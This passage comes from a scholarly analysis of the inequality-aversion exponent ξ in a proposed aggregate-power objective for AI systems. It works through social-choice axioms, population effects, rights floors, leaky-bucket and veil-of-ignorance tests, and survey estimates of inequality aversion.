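The case for a ceiling (P4) is that, without one, an AI could justify taking a bit from each of a million people by giving one person slightly more than a million bits. But an axiom about unlimited power is an odd basis for conclusions about ordinary people. For example, a function that rises in a straight line to 100 bits and then levels off has a ceiling, but it is neutral about inequality between people below 100 bits. P5 excludes this function by requiring the curve to bend in the same way at every level of power. P5 therefore extends the aversion to inequality that P4 requires at the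 extreme to the whole range.

### Rules that use people's rank

Without separability, a person's weight can depend on their rank from weakest to strongest. The best-known rules of this kind are the generalized Gini rules, which Weymark adapted to sets of opportunities. He characterized one class that ranks distributions by how equal they are and another that ranks them by how good they are, and an AI would need the second.

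A simple version for three people multiplies the weakest person's bits by 5, the middle person's by 3 and the strongest's by 1, and adds up the results. Suppose Ana has 2 bits and Ben has 5, and an AI could change this to 3 bits each without affecting a third person, Carla. If Carla has 0 bits, she is the weakest either way. The score is 0 + 6 + 5 = 11 without the change and 0 + 9 + 3 = 12 with it, so the change is an improvement. If Carla has 10 bits, she is the strongest either way, and the change lowers the score from 10 + 15 + 10 = 35 to 15 + 9 + 10 = 34. The AI should therefore help Ana at Ben's expense in the first case but not in the second, although Ana and Ben start with the same bits in both.

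Kranich, who insisted on considering the third person, would see nothing wrong with that. Carla is relevant if what matters is how far people fall behind others, but it is hard to see why she should be if what matters is what Ana and Ben can do with their lives.

Separability also has practical advantages. An AI that uses a separable rule can ignore everyone its action doesn't affect, whereas one that uses ranks needs to know where the affected people stand among everyone else. Heitzig and Potham add that a separable rule lets the AI estimate the sum by sampling. How well this works depends on the exponent. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, calculate how far the generalized mean of a random sample can differ from that of the whole society. For any finite exponent, the chance of a given error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. For the minimum,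 they guarantee only that the chance of error is no greater than the share of people left out, so a sample of 90% of the population could still miss the weakest person one time in ten.

Giving up separability alone would not allow the pure Gini rules. They would still violate P4, because the strongest person's contribution grows without limit if their weight is positive. But it would allow mixtures. For example, a rule could multiply the weakest person's 2^(−ξI) by 1, the next person's by 1/2, the next by 1/3 and so on before taking the logarithm. This rule satisfies the other eight axioms, but its designers would have to choose a list of weights as well as ξ.

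### Rules in which a common loss can change the ranking

Without P5, the other axioms allow f to be any increasing, strictly concave function that approaches zero. If f is −1/(1 + I), for example, a small gain to someone with 0 bits counts 121 times as much per bit as one to someone with 10 bits, which in turn counts only 3.6 times as much as one to someone with 20. With −2^(−ξI), this ratio is the same for any two people 10 bits apart.

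The two functions can therefore differ in whether adding the same number of bits to everyone changes a ranking. The function −1/(1 + I) ranks two people with 1 and 2 bits above two with 0 and 6. But if everyone has 10 more bits, it ranks 10 and 16 above 11 and 12. Under the formula for P, the more equal pair ranks higher in both comparisons if ξ is above about 0.62, and lower in both if ξ is below that.

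One argument for −1/(1 + I) is that a person with 10 bits already has 1,024 options, so it may not matter much that someone else has far more. The same gap looks much worse when the person has 0 bits, and so only one option. Accepting P5 means denying that this difference in level could ever change the ranking.

P5 is also less secure than its name, "delay invariance", suggests. In Heitzig and Potham's model, everyone always has at least one goal that is already attained, and delay can't lower its capability of 1. Delay therefore never reduces all of a person's capabilities by the same factor, so P5, read literally, never applies. The proof avoids this problem by letting individual power take any value, even though nobody in the model can have less than 0 bits. A simple repair is to require directly that taking the same number of bits from everyone never changes a ranking, provided nobody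 drops below zero. The same three functions follow, but the axiom is then a claim about distributions of power, and the intuition about delay no longer supports it.

Real delays don't affect everyone equally. In the model, each person discounts the future at their own rate. With ζ = 2, someone with a discount factor of 0.99 loses about 0.03 bits by waiting one step for a goal, while someone with a factor of 0.9 loses about 0.3 bits. Unequal losses like these can change the ranking at any positive ξ, but not the ranking by total bits, because a given person's loss is the same in every outcome.

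A better defense of P5 is that it keeps the ranking the same when an error multiplies everyone's options by the same factor. Under −1/(1 + I), such an error can change the ranking. Anyone who prefers that function has to show that zero bits marks a real point in people's lives and isn't just a result of how the model divides up goals.

### Why additional people count as a loss

If n people all have I bits, the sum inside P is n × 2^(−ξI), so

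P = ξI − log₂ n.

Doubling the population therefore lowers P by exactly 1 bit, whatever ξ and I are, if the existing people's power stays the same and the newcomers have the same distribution of power. Adding a single person also lowers P, as the fourth person with 6 bits did, unless their arrival increases other people's power enough to compensate.

If the population doubles, everyone needs 1/ξ more bits of power to compensate. At ξ = 2 that is half a bit, or 41% more options, and at ξ = 1 it is one bit, or twice as many options. At ξ = 0.1 it is ten bits, or 1,024 times as many. If the world's population grew from 8 to 10 billion, everyone would need 25% more options at ξ = 1, but more than nine times as many at ξ = 0.1. Because ξ also sets the aversion to inequality, the designers can't adjust that aversion without changing how population counts, and a low ξ that looks moderate on inequality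 is extreme on population.

Adding a person with more than 0 bits raises the total number of bits, which is the ranking used at ξ = 0, but lowers P at any positive ξ, however small. The sum of bits is therefore the limit of P as ξ approaches 0 only if the population stays the same.

Deaths raise a more alarming problem. For the three people with 1, 3 and 6 bits, P is 0.64 at ξ = 1. If the weakest dies, P rises to 2.83 if that person is dropped from the sum, but falls to −0.19 if they stay in it with 0 bits. A designer would clearly want the second treatment, which also fits the model's fixed set of people. But if that set includes everyone who might ever live, each with 0 bits until birth, births count as gains. Whether the AI favors or opposes population growth then depends on how the dead and the unborn are counted, which none of the nine axioms covers. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that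 problems of population ethics are likely to arise when their measure is applied on a very large scale.

One solution is to give up P4 and rank by the generalized mean of options, which stays the same when the population doubles in this way. Without P4, the first part of the proof no longer makes ξ the same for every population size, so the designers need another axiom to link a small group to a large one. They also need P6 or P7 to make ξ positive. The mean still improves when the weakest person drops out, rising from 4.7 options to 14.2 for the same three people. The effect of adding someone also depends on how much power the others have, even though their power doesn't change, so adding a person with 4 bits raises the mean in a weak population and lowers it in a strong one.

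Another option is to keep the ceiling on a person's score but raise it above zero. *Social criteria for evaluating population change* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1984) derives from axioms a class of rules called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Under these rules, adding a person makes things better if they are above a critical level, worse if they are below it, and neither if they are exactly at it. Ranking by P amounts to setting the critical level at infinity. With a critical level of 3 bits and ξ at 1, a newcomer with 6 bits would add 1/8 − 1/64 ≈ 0.11 to the total score, and a newcomer with 1 bit would subtract 1/2 − 1/8 ≈ 0.38.

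A finite critical level fits the common view that it is not bad for a capable person to come into existence. But it conflicts with P5 when the outcomes being compared have different populations. If everyone loses 4 bits, the newcomer with 6 bits drops to 2, and adding that person makes things worse, where before it was an improvement. The critical level is also a second number that someone has to choose.

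### How far power can be compared between people

An older group of theorems restricts the exponent in a different way, based on what the numbers for different people mean. If two sets of numbers contain the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do, a ranking should not depend on which set we use. The less information the numbers contain, the more ways there are to rewrite them, and the fewer rules give the same ranking for every version.

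Measuring power in options or in bits (the base-2 logarithm of options) can change which outcome has the higher total. Suppose one outcome gives two people 16 options and 1 option, and another gives them 4 and 8. The first has more total options, 17 to 12, but the second has more total bits, 5 to 4. Someone who thinks we can tell only who has more power, not how much more, has no reason to prefer either unit, so they can't use either total. They can still rank outcomes by the weakest person's power, which is higher in the second outcome in both units.

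Kevin Roberts proved several theorems of this kind in 1980, and *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) collects results by him and others. The table gives the main ones. All assume that a distribution that is better for everyone ranks higher and that rankings don't change abruptly. All but the first also assume anonymity, and the last three assume separability and at least three people.

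| What the numbers allow us to compare | Rules that qualify |
|---|---|
| Nothing between people | The level of one named person, a "dictator" |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | The sum |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | The level at one place in the order, such as the weakest |
| Gains, losses and levels, with an arbitrary unit and zero | The sum |
| The same, with a fixed unit and an arbitrary zero | The exponential family, including the sum |
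| The same, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit | Generalized means, including the sum |

Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a similar table, based on Roberts, to decide how an AI that runs a government should add up citizens' satisfaction. They define such an AI as aligned if it maximizes the expected generalized mean of satisfaction over time, and the table shows which exponents each level of comparability allows: only the sum, only an extreme, both of these, or the whole family. The table has no row for a fixed unit with an arbitrary zero, which is the situation P5 describes. It also doesn't list separability as a condition, and without separability the generalized Gini rules would also qualify wherever gains and levels are both comparable.

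The row for an arbitrary zero closely matches Proposition 4. An arbitrary zero means that adding the same amount to everyone's number changes nothing, which is P5 applied to bits. Adding a bit to everyone's power doubles everyone's options, so under P5 the unit of options is arbitrary too. This is why the exponential family in bits and the generalized means in options are the same rules. Blackorby and Bossert's statement of the theorem includes only the sum and the inequality-averse exponentials in the family. But 2^(ξI), which favors inequality, satisfies the same conditions, so fixing the sign of ξ again requires a further axiom.

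Power might escape these restrictions because anyone can count goals. Economists worry about comparing satisfaction because no outside object measures it for two people at once. Heitzig and Potham point out that a capability has a natural range from 0 to 1, which utility lacks. The philosopher Nebel (2024) holds that welfare can plausibly be measured, at most, on a scale with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, which allows ratios between people. A count of options has a fixed unit as well. If we take the count at face value, there is only one way to write the numbers, so the theorems exclude nothing.

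But the count depends on the list of goals, which may divide some people's goals more finely than others'. A ranking is safe from such errors only if it stays the same when each person's bits shift by a different amount, and only the sum of bits meets that condition. Caradonna and Raines (2026) show a similar limit for utility in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, where choosing a common unit of measurement identifies utilities only up to an additive constant. For power, the remedy is to use the same list for everyone. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the goals from statistics about people in general or treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Either way, any aversion to inequality in bits rests on the assumption that the common list describes different people's lives about equally well.

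Even a common list does not settle the unit. Nebel separately studies what follows if welfare can be measured like length, by combining things so that their measures add up. Bits from unrelated choices add up in this way. Such a scale has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, whereas P5 treats the zero as arbitrary. If both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, the sum of bits is the only option left, and P4 excludes it.

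The unit of power can change without any change in people's situations. Suppose the AI's model lists goals for a single year, and a new version lists goals for two years, with the same options available in the second year whatever people chose in the first. Someone with 8 options a year now has 64 two-year plans, so their power goes from 3 bits to 6. Everyone's bits double, which has the same effect on the ranking as doubling ξ. At ξ = 0.5, for example, two people with 0 and 6 bits rank above two with 1 and 2, but 0 and 12 rank below 2 and 4. To keep the original ranking, designers would have to halve ξ to 0.25.

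## Arguments from cases for a higher or lower value

The axioms do not determine ξ, so choosing a value requires looking at specific cases and judging which trade-offs an AI should accept. Philosophers and economists have devised many such cases for money, welfare and freedom, but only one case about power has yielded a number.

### Taking away someone's last choice

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 because of a case in which an AI could take away a person's last binary choice. This would reduce that person's power from 1 bit to 0 and increase the power of someone else who already has at least 1 bit. At ξ = 1, no gain to the second person makes up for the first person's loss.

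Before the change, the first person's term in the sum inside P is 1/2 and the second person's is at most 1/2, so the sum is at most 1. After the change, the first person's term is 1. The second person's term shrinks as they gain power but never reaches zero, so the sum is above 1. A larger sum is worse, so P has fallen.

The guarantee holds when ξ is at least 1 and fails below that. At ξ = 0.9, for example, increasing the second person's options from 2 to about 19 is enough to offset the first person's loss. The case therefore supports a minimum for ξ rather than a specific value, and Heitzig and Potham chose the minimum.

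Corollary 4.1 in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper extends the case to several winners. Suppose k other people start with 1 bit each. Before the change, the k + 1 terms add up to (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards the loser's term is 1, and the winners' terms are small but positive. The change therefore can't raise P if

(k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1, or in other words k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

If k is any larger, big enough gains to the winners do make up for the loss.

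At ξ = 1, the protection is guaranteed only against a single winner, and it is already weak against two. If two winners and one loser all start with 2 options (1 bit), the sum is 3/2. If the winners end up with X options each and the loser with only one, the sum becomes 1 + 2/X, which is below 3/2 when X exceeds 4. So under the formula, raising two people from 1 bit to just over 2 bits each justifies leaving a third with no choice at all. With 101 winners, slightly more than 2.02 options each is enough.

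Winners who are already powerful can contribute less because their terms start small. If they start at b bits, the limit on k becomes (1 − 2^(−ξ)) × 2^(bξ). The table gives the largest number of winners whose gains cannot make up for one person losing their last choice, however much they gain.

| ξ | Winners start at 1 bit | Winners start at 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 512 |
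| 2 | 3 | 786,432 |
| 3.3 | 8 | 7.7 billion |
| 33 | 8.6 billion | over 10^99 |

Protecting one person's last choice against 8 billion others therefore takes a ξ of about 33 if the others have 1 bit each, and about 3.3 if they have 10 bits each. The same judgment that a last choice deserves protection thus implies two values of ξ, both above 1, that differ by a factor of ten.

Axiom P5 makes the formula treat the loss of a person's last choice like any other halving of their options. At ξ = 1, someone who falls from 1,024 options to 512 has the same protection against the gains of an equally powerful person as someone who falls from 2 options to 1. Many people would accept this protection for the fall from 2 to 1 but see no reason for it in the fall from 1,024 to 512.

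No value of ξ protects a person's last choice against someone who has even less. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while another rises from 0 to slightly more than 1, P rises at every ξ, because the two have in effect changed places and one has come out slightly ahead. Very few people have as little as 1 bit. A reasonably detailed list of goals gives even a prisoner more, since prisoners can decide whether to read, sleep or write a letter. A judgment about people with exactly two options may therefore never apply directly to anyone the system deals with.

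### Minimal rights and floors

Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, citing Corollary 4.1 as an example. They argue that the idea of minimal individual rights can motivate it, and refer to work by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura.

However, that work describes rights differently. *Individual Rights and Social Evaluation* (Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1996) models a system of rights as a game form, a set of rules specifying what each person may do and what happens for each combination of actions. Amartya Sen's older approach gives people a "protected sphere" of personal matters. Suzumura (2007) explains in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* that people get their way within their own sphere whatever others think, and that Sen's minimal version requires only that at least two people have such a sphere. In both approaches, a right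 settles a matter without anyone adding up gains and losses. The corollary's protection depends entirely on such a sum, and at ξ = 1 it can fail when a second person stands to gain.

Rights also concern particular choices, while P depends only on how many options each person has. Suppose an AI could force a woman to leave her home for a city where she would have twice as many options, and nobody else would lose any. P would rise at every ξ, but a right to decide where to live would forbid the move.

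Sen proved that a similar conflict arises with preferences. No method of social choice that works for all possible preferences can both respect even minimal protected spheres and always follow unanimous preferences. Suzumura formalizes one solution, which relies on at least one person being "liberal", meaning that they want their own preferences to count only where these are compatible with the choices other people make within their own protected spheres. An AI's designers could similarly restrict P by ignoring gains in power that come from overriding someone's protected choices.

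In *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, Suzumura and Yoshihara divide the problem into two stages, in which society first decides on a system of rights and people then act within it. *How to Take Rights Seriously* applies a related idea to economic development. It treats minimal rights as floors or ceilings on measurable quantities, guaranteed to every generation, and sets their levels by considering how much they would reduce welfare. An AI could apply a similar floor by refusing any action that would leave someone with less than, say, 3 bits, and then use P with a moderate ξ to choose among the remaining actions.

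A floor avoids the main side effect of a very high ξ. At ξ = 33, a small gain in bits to one person counts 8.6 billion times as much as the same gain to someone 1 bit ahead, even if both have thousands of options. A floor strongly protects the people with the least power and lets designers choose how much inequality matters above it.

A floor on each person's power has its own problems. Almost every action carries some tiny risk of pushing someone below the floor, so designers have to set how much of this risk the AI may take. If the AI can keep only one of two people above the floor, it needs another rule to choose between them. A small measurement error can also matter a great deal for someone close to the floor.

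Heitzig and Potham consider constraints, such as letting the AI serve its current user as long as expected long-term aggregate power doesn't fall below its present level. They warn that a constraint like this might leave the AI with no permissible action. Because the constraint applies to the aggregate, it also wouldn't stop the AI from taking one person's last choice if others gained enough.

Despite these problems, a floor is a better response to the last-choice case than any value of ξ, because it doesn't weaken as the number of winners grows. But designers who adopt a floor lose their reason for setting ξ to 1, and then have to justify the value of ξ using trade-offs between people who are all above the floor.

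### One large loss against many small gains

*The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden 2010) shows that two natural views conflict under replication invariance, the condition that making the same number of copies of everyone doesn't change how two outcomes rank. The first view is that tiny gains to people who are already well off, however many there are, should never justify a large loss to someone badly off. The second is that large gains to many people can justify a tiny loss. Anyone who accepts the first view and replication invariance has to accept maximin, which rules out the second view.

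Suppose that no number of gains of 0.01 bits can justify taking 1 bit from a badly off person. Now imagine 1,000 identical cities, each with one badly off person and 100 well-off people. An AI takes 1 bit from one badly off person and gives 0.01 bits to each of the 100,000 well-off people, which by assumption makes things worse. It then repeats this for each of the other badly off people. By the end, every badly off person has lost 1 bit and every well-off person has gained 10. Each step made things worse, so the result is worse than the start.

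By replication invariance, the same must hold in the original city, so taking 1 bit from one person is not worth giving 10 bits to each of the other 100. With more copies of the city, the argument works for any gain in place of 10 bits. It also works for losses smaller than 1 bit, as long as the gains in each step shrink with the loss. It follows that no loss to the worst-off person is acceptable, however small the loss and however much others gain.

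The formula for P satisfies replication invariance, because copying everyone multiplies the sum in both outcomes by the same number. So at any finite ξ, small gains can outweigh a large loss if enough people receive them. A designer could rule this out for the actual population by picking a high enough ξ, such as the 33 in the table. But that comes close to maximin, where a tiny gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses for everyone else. Suppose that 8 billion people have 10 bits each and one person has 1 bit. The AI could raise that person from 2 options to 2.014, which with ζ = 2 is equivalent to a 12% chance of attaining a third goal. At ξ = 33, this gain justifies reducing everyone else from 1,024 options to just over 4.

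Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, ask whether a theory can give the worse off some priority that isn't absolute and doesn't come from adding up benefits. Such a theory would fall between utilitarianism, which gives the worse off no priority, and leximin, which gives them absolute priority by comparing distributions first by their worst-off person, then by their second worst-off and so on. No value of ξ gives such a theory, since every finite value adds up benefits and the infinite limit gives absolute priority.

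### Transfers that leak

The American economist Arthur Okun proposed a different test in 1975. He asked how much money could leak from a bucket carrying it from the rich to the poor before you would stop. Atkinson used the same idea to explain what values of his ε mean. If one person has q times as much as another, a small transfer from the richer to the poorer is worthwhile if at least a fraction q^(−ε) arrives. For options, ε is 1 + ξ, which gives the following minimum fractions.

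| ξ | Giver has 2 times the options | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 32% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 1% | one millionth |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.1% | one billionth |

Someone who would accept the loss of three quarters of the options in the first case should therefore choose ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham illustrate that value with the same exchange in the opposite direction, where giving five options to one person makes up for taking one from another who has half as many. The example uses five because four would fall just short.

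A person's answers about different gaps can contradict each other. Someone who would accept losing at most half the transferred options when the giver has twice as many as the recipient is committed to ξ = 0. If they set the same limit when the giver has 100 times as many, that implies a ξ of about −0.85. No single value of ξ fits someone who sets the limit at half whatever the gap. Designers who rely on this test should therefore ask about gaps of the size their AI is likely to meet.

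Options are also harder to value than money. Most people have some idea of what an extra $100 means to a poor family, but hardly anyone has an idea of what the 2,001st option means to someone who has 2,000. Transfers can also reduce or increase the total amount of power. When the landowner had to open the road, the tenant gained only about a third as many options as the landowner lost. When the largest shareholder gave up two votes, the others together gained twice as much voting power as the largest shareholder lost. An AI needs a good model of such effects before its tolerance for leaks makes any difference.

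### Choosing without knowing who you will be

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. John Harsanyi, who used the idea in the 1950s, assumed that each person is equally likely to end up in anyone's place, and concluded that they would choose the highest average utility. John Rawls thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for assigning probabilities and would want to make the worst position as good as possible.

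If you have an equal chance of being anyone behind the veil, aversion to inequality becomes aversion to risk, so people could work out ξ by considering a gamble. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you will have 2 options or 1,024. The generalized mean gives the number of guaranteed options that would be equally good: 279 at ξ = −0.5, 45 at ξ = 0, just under 4 at ξ = 1 and 2.8 at ξ = 2. At ξ = 1, the number stays below 4 even if the better outcome is a million or a billion options. People who would choose the coin toss over 4 guaranteed options therefore need a ξ below 1.

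Rawls applied maximin, which corresponds to an unlimited ξ, only to such things as income, wealth and the powers that come with offices. He gave equal basic liberties priority over economic gains. His theory is thus closer to a floor of rights with a separate rule above it than to a single formula for all kinds of power.

Harsanyi also proved an aggregation theorem that doesn't need the veil. If individuals and society all make consistent choices under risk, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* discusses a proposal to have an AI carry out what humanity would want on reflection. It uses the theorem to argue against a separate term for equality in an AI's objective. People's own utilities already contain their aversion to risk,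 so adding one could lead the AI to make a choice that everyone opposes.

This can happen with power. Suppose an AI can either give two people 2 options each or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 64 options and which gets 1. If both people judge prospects by the expected number of bits, both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an average of 3 bits instead of 1. At ξ = 1, however, the AI gives them 2 options each, because the sum inside P is then 1, compared with 1 + 1/64 after the toss, whichever way the coin lands.

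One reply is that there is no conflict if people are as averse to risk as the AI is to inequality. The argument then supports setting ξ by people's attitudes to risk, which could make it high or low. Sen's deeper reply, as *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* summarizes it, is that Harsanyi never showed that the utilities that describe a person's choices under risk also measure their well-being. Someone might happily gamble with their own options and still think it wrong to leave another person with only one. After the toss, one of the two people has lost, and the other's 64 options don't compensate them. Heitzig and Potham's formulas allow for this reply, since they use a separate parameter for aversion to uncertainty.

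### Freedom from domination

Some arguments for equality don't rely on giving anyone extra weight. On the republican view of freedom, a person is dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else could interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if that person never does. Philip Pettit, a leading modern defender of this view, argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a state that only tried to maximize non-domination would also have to aim for rough equality. A person's security depends on other people's power as well as their own, so strengthening the strong adds little to their security and makes others less secure.

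If individual power works in the same way, an AI could rank outcomes by total bits and would usually favor equality without a positive ξ. The landowner's road gives this some support, since opening it raised the total from 6.46 bits to 7. But opening it also lowered total options from 34.75 to 24, so the argument depends on the unit. The argument also fails where power grows much faster than the resources behind it, as with equipment that is nearly useless until it is complete.

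Pettit's standard is also a threshold. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that citizens should have equal and adequate security in their basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and choosing where to live. Security is adequate if people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. This doesn't require complete protection, because some forms of interference impose only trivial penalties, and social norms may be enough to stop richer people from using some of their power. Someone who accepts this standard has a reason to want a floor, but no obvious reason for a high ξ above it.

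A high ξ also can't make up for what the power measure leaves out. Pettit holds that a person at another's mercy has a complaint however unlikely the other is to interfere. As the tenant's case showed, such a person loses little power in Heitzig and Potham's measure if interference is unlikely. Raising ξ gives the tenant more weight, but the measure still leaves out the landowner's control.

### Useful inequalities and leveling down

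Pettit's paper is a reply to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic complaint is about being another person's inferior. Pettit reports that Kolodny regards differences in power as less bad, or not bad at all, when certain factors "temper" them. The difference may be brief, limited to some contexts, easy to escape, subject to egalitarian rules, or part of a deeper relationship between equals.

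Much of the power that judges, doctors and parents have over other people is limited. A judge has power over the parties only in the case before the court, a patient can often change doctors, and parents gradually lose their authority as a child grows up. Ranking by P reflects these limits only insofar as they affect how many goals each person can attain. A 5-bit gap between two people carries the same weight whether one is the other's doctor for an afternoon or owner for life. This is a reason to keep ξ low, because a high value makes the AI work hard to close gaps that nobody has reason to resent.

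However, useful inequalities often help the weaker side too, and the AI can take that into account. Suppose a town of 1,000 people has a court. The judge has 12 bits, and everyone else has 6 because they can rely on contracts. Without the court, the judge would have 6 bits and the others 5.9. P is higher with the court at every ξ, since everyone has more power.

The same point answers the leveling-down objection, which is that egalitarians must welcome a change that makes the better off worse off and helps nobody. Rules that measure only equality, such as Kranich's, do count such changes as improvements, but P falls whenever someone loses power and nobody gains any.

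A parent who gives a child free access to the medicine cabinet increases the child's options now but may leave the child with none later. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to give people the means to harm themselves only if it believes that they most probably won't. The weight it gives to the child's later power depends mainly on how strongly it discounts the future, not on ξ.

A milder form of the objection applies when the weak gain very little. Suppose one person has 20 bits, or about a million options, and another has 2 options. The weaker person could gain the equivalent of a 12% chance of attaining a third goal. At ξ = 1, the AI would let the stronger person fall to about 290 options for this gain. At ξ = 0.1, it would let them lose about 27,000 of their million. Even the first trade may be right if the third goal is important enough, but both look absurd if it is trivial, and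 P doesn't depend on the goal's importance.

The choice of ξ matters a great deal when judges help many people a little at one person's expense. Suppose a prison sentence would reduce an offender from 8 bits to 1, while each of their neighbors, who also have 8 bits, would gain 0.01 bits from feeling safer. The second column of the table shows how many neighbors it takes to justify the sentence. The third column assumes instead that the only benefit is preventing the offender from killing one neighbor. It shows the lowest probability of a killing that would justify the sentence, if the victim stays in the sum with 0 bits and the AI averages the sum over the possible outcomes. The row for ξ = 0 uses total bits.

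| ξ | Neighbors who each gain 0.01 bits | Probability of a killing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 900 | 84% |
| 1 | about 18,400 | 50% |
| 2 | about 1.2 million | 25% |

A higher ξ makes it harder to justify imprisoning an offender because a whole city feels slightly uneasy. It also lets the AI support imprisonment on weaker evidence that the offender is dangerous, because death leaves the victim even worse off than prison leaves the offender. A criminal court wouldn't accept a 25% chance of a future killing as grounds for a sentence. The defendant has a right to a trial about what they have already done, and no value of ξ can replace that right.

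## Surveys and experiments on aversion to inequality

Judgments about an offender's sentence or a person's last choice depend on who is judging. Since the 1990s, economists have asked students and members of the public about similar trade-offs and calculated the value of ε that each answer implies. Nearly all of this work concerns money or health.

### How an answer becomes a number

For *Leaky Bucket in the Real World*, Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2007) mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 3,000 Finns aged 18 to 75, and 45% replied. In one question, they asked whether respondents would still favor higher taxes on people with more than €3,300 a month after tax, to pay for help to people with less than €800, if only €25 of every €100 reached the poor. The rest would be lost because high earners might work less and administration would cost money.

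The richest tenth of Finns had about four times the income of the poorest tenth. As with Okun's bucket, the transfer is worthwhile if at least a fraction 4^(−ε) arrives, so with a quarter arriving it breaks even at ε = 1. A "yes" therefore implies an ε above 1, and a "no" an ε below 1. More generally, if the giver has q times as much as the recipient and someone would accept the transfer down to a fraction s arriving,

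ε = ln(1/s) / ln q.

Each person saw only one of four versions, with different losses. The same questionnaire asked them to choose between two wage structures. In one version, a low earner made €1,570 a month, an average earner €2,340 and a high earner €3,480. The alternative was €1,280, €2,580 and €5,190, which is higher on average but more unequal. The table shows the answers to both questions. About a third of the people could not say, and the second and third columns leave them out.

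| Break-even ε | In favor of the transfer | Against the transfer | Prefer the more equal wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (€50 arrives) | 30% | 36% | 72% |
| 1 (€25 arrives) | 29% | 37% | 66% |
| 2 (€6 arrives) | 23% | 46% | 61% |
| 3 (€1.50 arrives) | 24% | 44% | 58% |

Opponents of the transfer outnumbered supporters even when half the money arrived, so Pirttilä and Uusitalo put the median ε below 0.5. But in every version of the wage question, most people preferred the more equal wages, which puts the median above 3. Of the 505 people who opposed the transfer, 320 preferred the more equal wages. The true gap between the two estimates may be wider, because if we treat the three wages in each structure as three people, the two structures in the version labeled ε = 1 are equally good at an ε of about 2.

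Pirttilä and Uusitalo suggest that people may support fair wages but not unconditional payments to people who don't work. They also point out that the transfer question states the loss, while respondents have to work it out in the wage question.

The amounts also had little effect on the answers. When the sum reaching the poor fell from €50 to €1.50, support fell by only six percentage points. Taken literally, this means that almost a quarter of Finns have an ε above 3 and hardly any have one between 0.5 and 3. It seems more likely that many people said whether they liked redistribution and paid little attention to the leak, in which case their answers are weak evidence about ε.

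Self-interest also affected the answers. About 40% of those who would have received money supported the transfer, compared with 10% of those who would have paid. *Risk, Inequality Aversion and Biases Born of Social Position* (Beckman, Formby and colleagues, 2004) likewise found that once participants knew their own position, inefficiency hardly affected their choices. Many researchers therefore ask people to choose for others, or for a society in which they don't know their place.

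### Estimates for income

The best-known early study is Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, which asked students in Australia and Israel about leaky transfers. Its estimates of ε were well below the values economists usually assumed; Pirttilä and Uusitalo give the median as 0.1 to 0.2. Someone with an ε of 0.2 would refuse a transfer from a person ten times as rich as the recipient if more than 37% of the money leaked. Seidl (2003), in *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, objected that the design forced participants to behave as if they favored inequality and gave them no way to perceive inequality as Atkinson's measure defines it.

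Amiel and colleagues also found that a rule based on the Gini index generally fitted the answers better than rules with constant inequality aversion did. Ranking by P is a rule with constant inequality aversion, so if students think about power as they did about income, no value of ξ would fit their answers well.

When people choose a society without knowing their place in it, a preference for equality may just be caution about their own prospects. Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, used choices between lotteries and between imagined societies to measure risk aversion and inequality aversion separately. Median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Economists often treat this figure as a measure of society's inequality aversion, but at least some of it reflects caution rather than concern for others. Most participants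 would also pay extra to live in a more equal society.

In *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021) collected 435 estimates from 24 publications. Some came from surveys and others from real tax systems and foreign aid. Studies of a whole income distribution or tax system usually gave values above 1, mostly between 1 and 2. Studies in which a particular person or group gave money to another usually gave values below 1. They found little support for values above 3. They admit that it takes a heroic assumption to infer what is right from what governments already do.

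Attitudes also depend on how the inequality came about. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism* (2020), Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden had Americans and Norwegians decide how to divide earnings between other people. The two groups differed in what they considered fair but gave similar weight to efficiency, and both gave more weight to fairness. A parameter that trades equality off against the total leaves out much of what guided these choices.

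### One study, three formats and two goods

In *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) surveyed about 2,000 people in England in 2016 and another 2,000 in 2017. They asked each person to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing what position the grandchild would have in it. In one question, incomes ranged from £20,000 to £100,000 in society A and from £30,000 to £70,000 in society B. In another, life expectancy ranged from 40 to 80 years in A and from 60 to 70 in B. In 2017 they added a follow-up question that depended on the first answer. In 2016 they also asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they agreed that reducing inequality was more important than improving the total.

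| Format | Average for income | Average for health |
|---|---|---|
| One choice of society (2016) | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| Choice with a follow-up (2017) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
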